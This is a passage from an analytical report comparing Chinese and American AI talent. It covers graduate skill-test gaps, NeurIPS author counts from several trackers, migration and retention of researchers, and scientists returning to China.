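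If scores are normally distributed and the bar is one standard deviation above the American average, 15.9 percent of American graduates clear it. The same bar is 1.8 standard deviations above the Chinese average, so 3.6 percent of Chinese graduates clear it. With CSET's 2020 totals of 820,000 American and 3.57 million Chinese graduates, that makes about 130,000 Americans and 128,000 Chinese, so China's 4.35-to-one lead in graduates disappears at this level.

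The table repeats the calculation for higher bars and smaller gaps.

| Bar, in SDs above the US average | US graduates above it | Chinese graduates, gap of 0.8 | Chinese graduates, gap of 0.4 | Chinese graduates, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130,000 | 128,000 | 288,000 | 566,000 |
| 2 | 18,700 | 9,100 | 29,300 | 81,200 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 260 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

With a gap of 0.8, the United States has twice as many graduates as China above the second bar and four times as many above the third. The two countries have equal numbers above the second bar when the gap is 0.56. If the gap halves to 0.4, China leads at every bar in the table, though only slightly at the highest. If the gap closes, China has 4.35 times as many graduates as the United States above every bar.

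A skill gap also weakens the argument that even a small top share of China's huge pool of graduates is a lot of people, because that argument assumes the same share of each country's graduates is good enough. If the bar is the score that one in a thousand American graduates reaches, and the gap is 0.8 standard deviations, only about 180 Chinese graduates reach it, compared with 820 Americans.

The results at high bars depend heavily on the assumption of equal spread. If Chinese scores spread 10 percent more widely than American ones, about 19,500 Chinese graduates clear the second bar, slightly more than the American number, instead of 9,100. The 2019 results give some support for equal spread, because elite students scored roughly 0.8 standard deviations above the average student in both countries. But that comparison is little evidence about the top one in a thousand, because the sample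 of 678 Chinese students would include fewer than one of them on average.

The calculation also applies a gap in computer science to all STEM graduates, including those with short-cycle degrees. Scott Rozelle, a Stanford economist who worked on the project, told Asia Experts Forum in *Uncritical thinking in China?* that the Chinese sample left out vocational and community colleges. Counting only bachelor's degrees would match the sample better, but estimates of China's total range from 2.2 times to almost six times the US total. With a gap of 0.8, the lowest estimate would give the United States twice as many graduates as China above the first bar and four times as many above the second. The highest would give China about 1.4 times as many as the United States above the first bar, but the United States would still have 1.5 times as many as China above the second.

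### The age of the data and the effort of the students

The project's data are about ten years old. The team planned the computer science exam for final-year students as part of a round of tests in 2016 and 2017. *Calibrating the Test of Relational Reasoning*, which uses other data from the same project, dates the Russian tests to November 2016 through April 2017. The students who took the exam are now in their early thirties, so their scores are a better guide to people doing AI work in 2026 than to those who will graduate in 2030.

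The students also had little reason to try hard, which would distort the comparison if students in one country tried harder than those in another. In its pilot, the team randomly gave students different messages before an exam. Promising a personal report raised scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, while telling students that the results would be used to compare universities made almost no difference. The team then offered everyone a report. For the computer science exam, it also excluded students who answered fewer than three-quarters of the questions, which would remove those who gave up but not those who guessed.

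In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) directly measured the effect of effort on test scores. They gave 447 American and 280 Shanghai pupils a 25-question mathematics test. Just before the test, they gave some of the Americans $25 and took back a dollar for each wrong or missing answer. The Shanghai pupils got a similar deal in renminbi. The money raised American scores by 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations and left Shanghai scores unchanged. Gneezy and colleagues found the same result in the 2019 published version, which adds a fourth Shanghai school.

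If university students behave in the same way, low effort reduced the American scores more than the Chinese scores, and the true gap is wider than 0.8. The opposite is also possible, since Chinese university students who expect to graduate however they perform may care less about a test than Shanghai schoolchildren do. But to explain the whole gap, low effort would have to reduce Chinese scores by about four times as much as it reduced American scores in the payment experiment.

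Andreas Schleicher, an official of the OECD's international school tests, told The Hechinger Report that he disagreed with the inference from the payment experiment that effort distorts such comparisons. Mathers, Finney and Hathcoat, in *Student Learning in Higher Education*, found that correcting for low effort made no discernible difference to measured learning gains among American university students. That makes effort a less likely explanation for the American gains in critical thinking, but it doesn't show how hard Chinese students tried.

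The exam also covered only bachelor's students, while many AI researchers have a doctorate. Some of the Chinese students who did well on it may since have earned doctorates and found jobs in the United States, so the American lead in test scores is a poor measure of the skill of people who work there.

### Newer evidence from China

Nobody seems to have given the computer science exam to a later class in all four countries. The closest thing to an update is *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students* (2026), in which Qu, Chang and Fan combined 79 studies from 2002 to 2025 with 8,860 participants. All the studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions, or its Chinese version. Chinese students averaged 42.6 percent correct, a moderate score according to the test's manual.

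Chinese undergraduates scored 0.34 standard deviations lower than American undergraduates, less than half the gap on the computer science exam. They did much worse at drawing inferences (0.85 lower) but better at evaluating claims (0.28 higher). If the overall gap were 0.34, China would be ahead at all three bars in the table above.

Even that gap is uncertain. It compares an average of 0.43 for Chinese undergraduates with 0.47 for Americans, but elsewhere in the same paper Qu and colleagues give Chinese undergraduates an average of 0.481, from a larger set of groups, which would put them slightly ahead. Most of the 79 studies are dissertations, over half tested senior high school pupils, and only eight report results for science or engineering students. Results also varied so much between studies that Qu and colleagues warn against treating their average as a precise estimate for all Chinese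 students.

Ma and Feng (2022), whom Qu and colleagues cite, gave an ETS critical thinking test to 1,042 students from top Chinese universities and found that they outscored American students. This is consistent with the 2021 paper, in which the losses came from non-elite universities, and it suggests that China's best students are not weak at critical thinking.

Chinese universities have also changed since Loyalka's team tested them. In 2018 the education ministry told them to make courses more demanding and to teach higher-order skills, although it did not make critical thinking a compulsory goal. Enrolment has also grown quickly, which may have brought in weaker students or stretched teachers. The first change would tend to raise students' skills and the second to lower them, and the available tests cannot show which had more effect. Loyalka told Perry that computer science departments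 in the United States are older and spend more per student, and that the other three countries could catch up given time and money.

### Exam scores and research performance

No study has shown that scores on these exams predict how good someone will be at AI research. When the 2019 paper came out, Stanford News reported that Loyalka's team would study how university skills relate to job outcomes. Economists have linked countries' school test scores to economic growth, but growth depends on much more than research.

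The evidence on how well test scores predict grades and wages is mixed. In a validation study of the Chinese version of the critical thinking test, scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with students' grades in the previous semester and accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in those grades. *Skill deficits among foreign-educated immigrants* compares adults in the United States of the same age and level of education. Immigrants with American degrees or schooling scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than natives in literacy but earned about the same wages. Immigrants educated abroad scored 0.82 standard deviations lower than natives and earned 11 percent less. Adjusting for how well they read English removed about half of their literacy gap.

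Employers seem to think that some tests are informative. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* describes technology companies using programming contests such as Google's Code Jam to find recruits. These contests are designed to find exceptional people, though, while a 66-question exam for ordinary students separates the average from the weak better than the excellent from the very good. A national average also reveals little about a team of 200, as DeepSeek's success with staff trained mostly in China illustrates.

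To include this uncertainty in the calculation above, suppose that exam scores have a correlation of *r* with research ability within each country, and that Chinese and American graduates are equal in everything else that makes a good researcher. A gap of 0.8 in exam scores then implies a gap of 0.8 × *r* in research ability. If *r* is 0.5, the gap is 0.4, and China has about 1.6 times as many graduates as the United States above the second bar. The two countries have equal numbers above that bar if *r* is 0.7, and the United States has more only if *r* is higher.

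## Counting elite AI researchers

Trackers of elite AI researchers count people who have published at a leading AI conference and look up where each one studied and works. The best known is the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, produced editions in 2020 and 2023. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the third edition, by Ma and Yang, in September 2026.

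### How the tracker works

All three editions use the authors of papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference held every December. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe the procedure for the first edition, which Sheehan co-wrote:

1. MacroPolo picked 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted for the 2019 conference at random.
2. It listed everyone who had written them, 675 people in all.
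3. It searched LinkedIn and personal or university websites for each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer.
4. It treated the country of the first degree as the author's country of origin, and used the current employer to decide where the author worked.
5. It calculated each country's share of the 675 authors.

The fourth step requires some judgement. The think tank MacroPolo warned in *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), its pilot study of the 2018 conference, that a first degree is an imperfect guide to origin. Someone born in China who went to university in the United States would count as American unless the researchers could find out where that person went to high school. The pilot also assigned employers to the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution.

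The headquarters rule can change which country gets credit for important work. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks. *Nature* found it to be the most cited study of this century, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Washington Post article. A tracker that goes by headquarters would credit the paper to the United States, while one that goes by location would credit it to China. He now works at both MIT and Google DeepMind, so a tracker would also have to choose between two employers.

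For the 2026 edition, Ma and Yang used a much larger sample, tracing 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, or about 40 percent. They took career histories from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools processed the data, and people checked the results.

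The larger sample reduces the role of chance. With 675 authors, chance could move the American share by about 4 percentage points either way, and by more if co-authors tend to work in the same country. With 10,280 authors, the margin is about one point. But a large sample can still be unrepresentative. Nobody can trace authors who have not entered a full career history, so the tracker will overstate a country's share if its authors fill in their profiles more carefully than others do.

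### Three editions

The table shows the results of the three editions as percentages of the authors traced.

| Conference | Papers accepted | Working in the US | Working in China | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 1,428 | 59 | 11 | 20 | 29 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 2,671 | 46 or 42 | 27 or 28 | 18 | 47 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5,823 | 34 | 41 | 13 | 57 |

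China was already the largest source of elite AI researchers in 2019, but most of them had left the country. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) attributes the American lead at the time to immigration, since people with first degrees from other countries produced two-thirds of the research at US institutions. By 2025, more elite researchers worked in China than in any other country. More researchers now stay in China after their first degree, although the United States still gains more people from abroad than it loses.

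The number of elite AI researchers working in the United States rose between 2019 and 2025, even though the American share fell. The 2019 sample had 3.9 authors per paper, so the whole conference had at most about 5,500 authors (fewer if some wrote several papers). If 59 percent worked for American institutions, that was at most 3,250 people. In 2025, 34 percent of 25,677 authors is about 8,800. The American total grew at least 2.7-fold in six years, while China's grew at least 17-fold, from 600 or fewer to about 10,400.

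Defining researchers' origin by their first degree also affects the count. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote in January 2025 that the United States still produced a larger share of top AI researchers. But WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* reports that in the 2022 edition, almost half of them had first degrees from China and about 18 percent from the United States. Both statements can be true only if "produced" refers to a later stage, such as graduate school or employment. A forecaster would use first degrees to judge how well a country's schools and universities supply AI research, and workplaces to see who does the research.

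### Why the figures for 2022 differ

Two Carnegie publications give different figures for where elite AI researchers worked in 2022. Ma and Yang put 46 percent in the United States and 27 percent in China. Sheehan and Zhuang, writing nine months earlier, put 42 percent in the United States and 28 percent in China.

The most likely cause is the rule for placing researchers in countries. MacroPolo's first edition went by headquarters when describing who worked at American institutions, and by physical location when describing where Chinese-trained researchers had ended up. American technology companies have many laboratories abroad. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, an analysis of smaller regions, found that most leading AI researchers in Europe outside universities worked for American companies. Counting by headquarters adds these researchers, and the staff of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, to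 the American total. That would raise the American share and slightly lower the Chinese one, consistent with the difference between 46 and 27 percent in one count and 42 and 28 percent in the other.

However, the wording of the two pieces suggests the opposite. Ma and Yang write about people working in each country, which sounds like a count by location, while Sheehan and Zhuang write about the shares of American and Chinese institutions. The two counts may also have treated graduate students differently, so the headquarters explanation is plausible but unproven.

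China overtook the United States between 2022 and 2025 whichever figures are right, but the size of the change depends on them. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the unrounded Carnegie shares as 46.4 percent for the United States and 27.1 percent for China in 2022, and 34.2 and 40.6 percent in 2025. On these numbers, an American lead of 19 points became a Chinese lead of 6, a swing of nearly 26 points. If the starting shares were 42 and 28 percent, the swing was about 20 points, and a forecaster who projects the trend forward would expect China's lead to grow more slowly.

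### The Economist's two counts

In March 2026 The Economist published two counts of its own in *China is winning the AI talent race*. The first uses data from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, to rank countries by their number of "top AI researchers" at NeurIPS 2025. It lists 2,152 for China and 1,810 for the United States.

These figures count papers by the country where the first author works, rather than individual researchers. The country totals add up to 5,763, almost exactly the number of papers accepted, so each paper appears about once, and someone who was first author of two papers would count twice. China has 37 percent of the total and the United States 31 percent.

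The first author of a machine learning paper has usually done most of the work, and counting only first authors prevents a country from raising its share by putting more names on each paper. But first authors are often doctoral students, so the count leaves out many of the senior people who direct the research.

For its second count, The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. This count is a useful check on Ma and Yang because it doesn't depend on which authors have complete OpenReview profiles. About 37 percent of the authors worked for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, and 51 percent had first degrees from China.

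All these shares are lower than Ma and Yang's. Chance could explain the difference in China's share of workplaces (37 against 41 percent), but it is less likely to explain the difference in Chinese first degrees (51 against 57 percent). The margin of error would be about 4 points even if each paper's authors all worked in one country, leaving only 600 independent cases. Ma and Yang may have traced an unusually high share of Chinese-trained authors. Both studies still put the ratio between the countries at about 1.2 to one in China's favour.

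### Counts beyond one conference

NeurIPS authors are a small share of AI researchers. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese summary of the Washington Post article. That ratio, 3.6 to one, is much closer to the ratio for all STEM graduates than to the ratio for conference authors. On this count, China has about 36 researchers per million people, slightly fewer than the 42 in the United States.

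Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, sixteen times as many as Digital Science, so Zeki must define AI talent far more broadly. The Zeki data exclude China, so they cannot establish the report's claim that the United States is "still home to more AI talent than any other country". Every other count here that covers both countries for 2025 puts China ahead, so the United States probably ranks first in the Zeki data only because China is missing.

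| Measure | United States | China | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 authors (Ma and Yang) | 34% | 41% | 1.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors (The Economist) | 32% | 37% | 1.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 papers by first author | 1,810 | 2,152 | 1.2 |
| Active AI researchers (Digital Science) | 14,000 | 51,000 | 3.6 |
| AI authors and inventors (Zeki) | 220,520 | not counted | unknown |

The agreement among the first three rows is weaker evidence than it looks because all three cover NeurIPS. Anything that makes that conference unrepresentative affects them all.

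### Whether conference authors are frontier talent

Ma and Yang give three reasons for using NeurIPS. Keeping to one conference lets them compare like with like over time. They consider NeurIPS authors the people most likely to advance the technology, and call them the "Navy Seals" of the field. Their data series, which now covers six years, is also the only continuous one on elite AI researchers. They add that NeurIPS authors work on problems that matter to companies, such as making models more capable, cheaper to run and smaller.

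The series is more useful than three unrelated surveys would be, but its editions are not fully consistent. The first drew on web searches, while the latest draws on profiles that researchers fill in themselves. The Economist's random sample suggests that this change of method did not create China's lead.

MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) gives that rate as 21.6 percent for 2019 and 25.6 percent for 2022. But the rate applies to papers, and researchers can submit more than one. If each paper has a one in four chance, someone who submits five has a 76 percent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.75⁵). Large research groups that submit many papers will therefore have many "elite" members. On the other hand, many AI researchers never submit to NeurIPS,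 so those who do may be better than average. The true percentile could be above or below 20.

The conference has also grown, accepting four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019 while its acceptance rate stayed near a quarter. If the number of very good researchers grew more slowly than that, a NeurIPS paper is a weaker sign of exceptional ability than it was in 2019. A tracker could keep its standard fixed by counting only researchers who wrote the best 1,428 papers of 2025, as many as the conference accepted in 2019. China's share of these researchers might be higher or lower than its share of all 2025 authors.

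Students complicate the count of researchers working in a country. MacroPolo included current graduate students among researchers at US institutions in 2019. It calculated that sending home all international students would cut the number of top AI students in the US by more than 60 percent and the total pool by nearly 20 percent. The ratio of these figures implies that students made up just under a third of the US pool.

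The proportion of students is probably higher in China now. Digital Science found that 47 percent of active AI researchers in China are students, against about 30 percent in the West. If the same proportions held among NeurIPS 2025 authors, non-students in the United States would make up 24 percent of all authors and those in China 22 percent. China's lead would then consist entirely of students. How this affects a forecast of China's AI capability depends on the forecast's date. Students are unlikely to be running large training projects in 2026, but by 2030 many will be experienced researchers and some may have moved abroad.

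The ranking of institutions is the clearest evidence that publishing at NeurIPS and building frontier models are different activities. Google was the top workplace for elite researchers in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua took the first two places in 2025. That year, companies made 87 of the notable AI models listed by Epoch AI, a research group, while universities made one on their own and five with companies. Stanford HAI lists 20 organisations that made notable models in 2025, and Google is second with 12. Peking University is not on that list, although it would be near the top if the institutional ranking predicted who builds the best models.

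Universities can still contribute to frontier models by training people whom companies later hire. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the Chinese-trained authors who were at American institutions in 2019. Of those still at American institutions six years later, almost half worked for companies, and many had moved there from universities. A count of conference authors may therefore be a better guide to how many researchers will be available to frontier laboratories in several years than to how many work there now.

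Differences in incentives may also exaggerate China's lead. The Economist notes that scientists in China often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies are more likely to release their work openly. Leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their methods secret. In its 2019 pilot study, MacroPolo argued that talent was one of the easiest AI inputs to measure because leading research was relatively open. That argument is weaker now, because developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 and disclosed the least about the most capable ones.

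China's lead of 6.4 percentage points among 25,677 authors is about 1,640 people. Some researchers are good enough for NeurIPS but do not publish there. If American laboratories employed about 1,640 more of them than Chinese laboratories, the two countries would be level. That number is large but not implausible. OpenAI alone credited 483 contributors on GPT-5, although these included marketing, design and leadership staff. Nobody has counted the researchers who do not publish, so the true balance is unknown.

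Older data suggest that China's share also falls as the standard rises. MacroPolo's pilot compared all 3,824 authors at NeurIPS 2018 with the 113 whose papers the organisers had chosen for oral presentation, a distinction for about the top 1 percent. About 25 percent of all the authors were born in China, compared with 9 percent of the oral presenters (10 of 113). A third of the Chinese-born authors in the larger group were at Chinese institutions, while all ten Chinese-born oral presenters were at American institutions or about to join one. The birthplace comparison is imprecise because it rests on a sample of 69 authors with Chinese surnames, but the contrast in workplaces is large.

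MacroPolo found that in 2022 the United States was still "far and away the leading destination" for the top 2 percent, even though China's share of the top 20 percent had more than doubled since 2019. China's share of the wider group has since risen by about another 13 percentage points, and its position in the top 2 percent has probably improved too. But China's lead among all authors doesn't establish that it leads in the top 2 percent. If a few hundred people matter most to frontier models, the top 2 percent is the more relevant group.

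The Economist projects that, on the trend of the past decade, top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one in 2028. The gap would be even larger if the changes in the Carnegie figures between 2022 and 2025 repeated, with China having 54 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2028 and the United States 22 percent, a ratio of about 2.5 to one. Another repetition would leave the United States with under 10 percent in 2031, which is hard to believe given that it now has about 8,800 such authors. Extending a trend from three conferences may give a fair estimate for the next one, but not for the decade after it. These projections also depend on publication habits as well as talent. If Chinese companies became as secretive as American ones, China's share of NeurIPS authors could fall even if no researchers left the country.

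## Where AI researchers train, move and stay

Many AI researchers work in a different country from the one that trained them. About two-thirds of elite researchers in the United States earned their first degrees elsewhere, and almost a third of elite researchers with first degrees from China work outside China. A forecast based on where people train therefore needs to allow for migration.

Published measures show that most Chinese researchers in the United States stay there, and that China keeps far more of its own researchers than before. Both can be true, though they seem to conflict, because they cover different people. A third published finding, that migration to the United States has almost stopped, is a misleading description of the data behind it.

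### Chinese researchers already in the United States

MacroPolo traced 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, of whom 100 had a first degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked up these 100 again in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries.

Losing 13 of the 100 researchers in six years is a rate of about 2.3 percent a year, in a period that included a pandemic, new visa restrictions and prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists. With a sample this small, chance alone could put the true share who stayed between about 79 and 92 percent. The study also locates researchers by their employer's headquarters, so it would not count a move to an American company's laboratory in China as a departure.

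The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and has raised more than a billion dollars. Stanford HAI lists three notable models from Moonshot in 2025, as many as from Meta. A tracker that only counts researchers would record his return as the loss of one in a hundred.

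The study starts with people who were in the United States in 2019, so it cannot show whether younger Chinese researchers are still arriving. Sheehan and Zhuang think fewer of the most talented are choosing to come.

### Researchers who stay in China

Ma and Yang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compare the country where each NeurIPS author took a first degree with the country where that person works. They report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These look like yearly flows, but they match a simple subtraction within the sample of 10,280 authors:

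| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the country | 3,516 | 4,174 |
| Authors with a first degree from the country | about 1,371 | about 5,903 |
| Difference | +2,145 | −1,729 |

The first row applies the unrounded workplace shares to the sample. The second follows from the published differences and gives shares of 13 and 57 percent, the same as those Ma and Yang report. The net figures therefore combine every move these people made between their first degree and 2025, including moves from decades ago.

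China's retention rate, the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in China, rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang give 37 percent for 2019. China's rate is still below South Korea's (77 percent) and the United States' (89 percent) but has passed Europe's (60 percent).

Returning researchers can explain only a small part of this rise. In 2019, 56 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions. If a tenth of them had gone home by 2025, as in the group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, China's retention rate would have risen from 37 to about 43 percent. The rest must come mostly from newer authors who never left China or who returned before publishing at NeurIPS. Ma and Yang's method does not separate these two groups, because it counts someone with a Beijing first degree, an American doctorate and a job in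 Shanghai as retained.

The proportion of Chinese-trained researchers who work abroad halved between 2019 and 2025, but the number abroad grew. Applying the shares to all NeurIPS authors gives at most about 1,000 Chinese-trained researchers outside China in 2019 and about 4,600 in 2025. This helps explain why the Chinese-trained share of elite researchers in the United States rose 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, even as China kept more of its graduates.

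Few researchers move in the other direction. Ma and Yang count 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees in the United States for every one with an American first degree in China, down from 46 in 2022. About 1,830 Chinese-trained authors in the sample work abroad, so at most about 60 American-trained authors can work in China, and some of those are probably Chinese citizens who returned home after studying in the United States. The fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence that Americans are moving to China, because the 2022 ratio came from a much smaller sample and may rest on a few people. Only about 100 of the 4,174 authors who work in China took their first degree in another country.

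### Yearly moves to the United States

The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford HAI states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent fall in the latest year alone. Lynch (2026) repeated the claim in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary for general readers. The numbers come from Zeki, the company whose talent data exclude China.

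The report's section on mobility measures only net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. For the United States, net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. The headline falls of 80 percent in one year and 89 percent since 2017 almost certainly describe net flow, not the number of people who arrive, because they imply plausible net flows of about 130 in 2024 and about 236 in 2017.

A country's net flow of researchers can fall sharply while arrivals change little. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive and 764 leave, a net gain of 236. If arrivals then fall by 10 percent to 900 and departures rise to 874, the net gain falls by 89 percent to 26.

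Measuring from 2017 also makes the decline look longer than it was. If the 2017 value was about 236, net flow rose for several years and fell only after 2022. It fell by about 195 between 2022 and 2024 and by about 104 the next year, so the yearly drop has been fairly steady. Stanford HAI calls the decline accelerating, but the percentage drop grew mainly because a similar yearly drop was measured against a smaller number.

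The units appear to be people per month, averaged over a year, because the 2025 figures for all 21 countries are whole numbers divided by twelve (India's −16.92, for example, is −203 ÷ 12). If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025, or about 1.8 and 0.1 percent of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors whom Zeki counts there now. Migration was barely adding to the American stock by 2025, but the United States still had the largest net gain of any country in the data, five times that of Britain, the next highest.

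### Late-recorded moves

People often update their career profiles months after they move. Zeki therefore assumes that people still live at their last known address and averages over twelve months, as Stanford HAI explains in the report's appendix. Both steps reduce noise but do not capture moves that people have not yet recorded. If researchers are equally slow to record arrivals and departures, the latest net flow will look too close to zero.

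This delay alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Four out of five moves would have to be missing to turn a true net flow of 130 into a recorded 26. The delay could also make the recorded net flow too high by hiding departures. Zeki notes that people are especially slow to update after layoffs, and someone who loses a job in California and goes home would still appear to be in the United States.

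A second delay probably arises because Zeki includes only people who have already contributed to AI research, datasets or models. A student who moved to Boston in 2025 has had almost no time to qualify, compared with eight years for one who moved in 2017. Since students are a major part of migration to the United States, the data would understate recent American gains in particular.

The estimates can change between editions of the data. In April 2025, Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) reported Zeki's finding that as many top AI people were leaving the United States as arriving. The newer data show a net inflow of about 130 a month in 2024 and 26 in 2025. Moves that were recorded late could explain the difference, but so could the change in sample, from about 800,000 people in 115 countries to 658,000 in 21.

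BCG (2026), a consultancy that tracks 221 million professionals through social network profiles, found a much milder decline, with international moves by people with AI skills falling by 12 percent in 2025. The United States gained share in the other categories of talent that BCG tracks but lost some in AI. If American arrivals had fallen by 80 percent while moves worldwide fell by 12 percent, the American share would have dropped by more than three-quarters, which is hard to reconcile with BCG's description of the country as "no longer extending its lead". BCG counts anyone who lists at least one skill such as data science or computer vision, so its AI workers are a far broader group than Zeki's.

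The previous edition of BCG's study, *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting*, used data to August 2025 and showed that the US share of the world's AI movers had risen by 2.4 percentage points. The newer edition, with a few more months of data and a revised method, showed a fall instead.

A third dataset comes from *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Marino Lazzaroni, 2026), a study for the European think tank interface that tracked 1.6 million technical AI professionals between April 2024 and September 2025. The share of the American AI workforce with first degrees from China fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent, while the share with first degrees from India rose from 15.6 to 19.0 percent. China's share also fell in France and Singapore.

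This seems to contradict Ma and Yang, who found a rising Chinese-trained share among elite researchers in the United States. Ma and Yang compare 2022 with 2025, while Pal and colleagues cover 17 months of a much broader workforce that includes software developers. Ordinary engineers may be going home while elite researchers stay. However, the Chinese-trained share could fall that far without anyone leaving if the measured American workforce grew by 38 percent, through hiring or better coverage. The data leave out China's own workforce, so they cannot show whether anyone who left went there.

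### Foreign doctorates over two decades

In official US surveys, people report where they live, which avoids the problem of outdated profiles. The table gives the share of foreign science and engineering doctorate holders from three countries who were still in the United States about five and ten years after graduating. The 2015 and 2021 figures come from the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) and a later edition, and the 2023 figures from NCSES.

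| Citizenship | Five years, 2015 survey | Five years, 2021 survey | Five years, 2023 survey | Ten years, 2015 survey | Ten years, 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 88% | 83% | 90% | 81% |
| India | 83% | 79% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| South Korea | 66% | 57% | 50% | 56% | 43% |

Most Chinese graduates still stay, and the five-year rate has changed little, though pandemic travel restrictions may have raised the 2021 figure. The ten-year rate has fallen by nine percentage points, so more Chinese graduates now seem to leave mid-career. The National Science Board warns that estimates from before 2011 may not be comparable with later ones, so it is hard to say how much higher the earlier rates were.

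The share of South Korean graduates still in the United States after five years fell from two-thirds in the 2015 survey to half in the 2023 survey. The newest group in the table graduated between 2017 and 2019 and includes 15,800 people from China, of whom 13,150 stayed. At South Korea's 2023 rate, only 7,900 would have stayed, about 1,750 fewer for each graduating year. China's stay rate may not fall in the same way, but its universities and technology companies now offer the kind of work its graduates once had to go abroad to find.

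The share of foreign doctorate recipients who planned to stay in the United States rose from 72.0 percent in 2018 to 75.8 percent in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. Those graduates answered before the visa changes of 2025. The data on intentions also cover all doctoral fields, and the data on stay rates cover all of science and engineering. AI graduates may behave differently because American AI companies pay so much.

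### Scientists who return to China

Evidence on who returns to China, and how they do afterwards, is better for the natural sciences than for AI. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) summarises a working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou. They used more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in highly selective journals in chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. They identified scientists of Chinese ethnicity by their names and counted them as returnees when their affiliation changed from an overseas institution to a Chinese one.

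The number of returnees grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, or about 24 percent a year. Nearly 10,000 returned over the period, more than half of them from the United States. Part of the growth must reflect the larger number of Chinese scientists abroad and publishing in these journals, so each scientist's chance of returning grew more slowly.

The average quality of returning scientists also rose. Ru and colleagues ranked Chinese scientists in the United States by citations and compared how likely the top and bottom halves were to return. Between 2003 and 2022, the top half's likelihood of returning rose by about 3 percentage points relative to the bottom half's. Almost all of the change came from chemistry, where the relative increase was about 5 points.

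After returning, chemists did better than similarly qualified colleagues who stayed in the United States, while life scientists did worse. Returning physicists did slightly better than Chinese physicists who stayed but worse than non-Chinese ones. China is also strongest in chemistry, where nearly half of the papers in these journals have authors based in China. If AI follows the same pattern, China's strength in AI research would attract the better researchers and help them do well. The careers of the ten who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's study fit this pattern, but ten people are too few to establish it.

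Returnees also seem to improve the work of those around them. Ru and colleagues found that when local scientists who already had foreign co-authors wrote their first paper with a returnee, their citation-based quality score rose by about 8 percent that year and by about 15 percent three years later. One more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17 percent among colleagues who had never worked with a returnee. Returnees probably caused only part of that 17 percent gain, because institutions that can recruit from abroad are often improving for other reasons, such as more money. Even a much smaller effect would mean that a count of returnees understates what China gains from them.

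### Policies that affect movement

China began recruiting scientists from abroad through government programmes in 2006. The best known are the Thousand Talents Program, launched in 2008, and Young Thousand Talents, launched in 2011 for younger scientists. Over the two years to October 2026, China also introduced a visa for scientists and offered foreign researchers large grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

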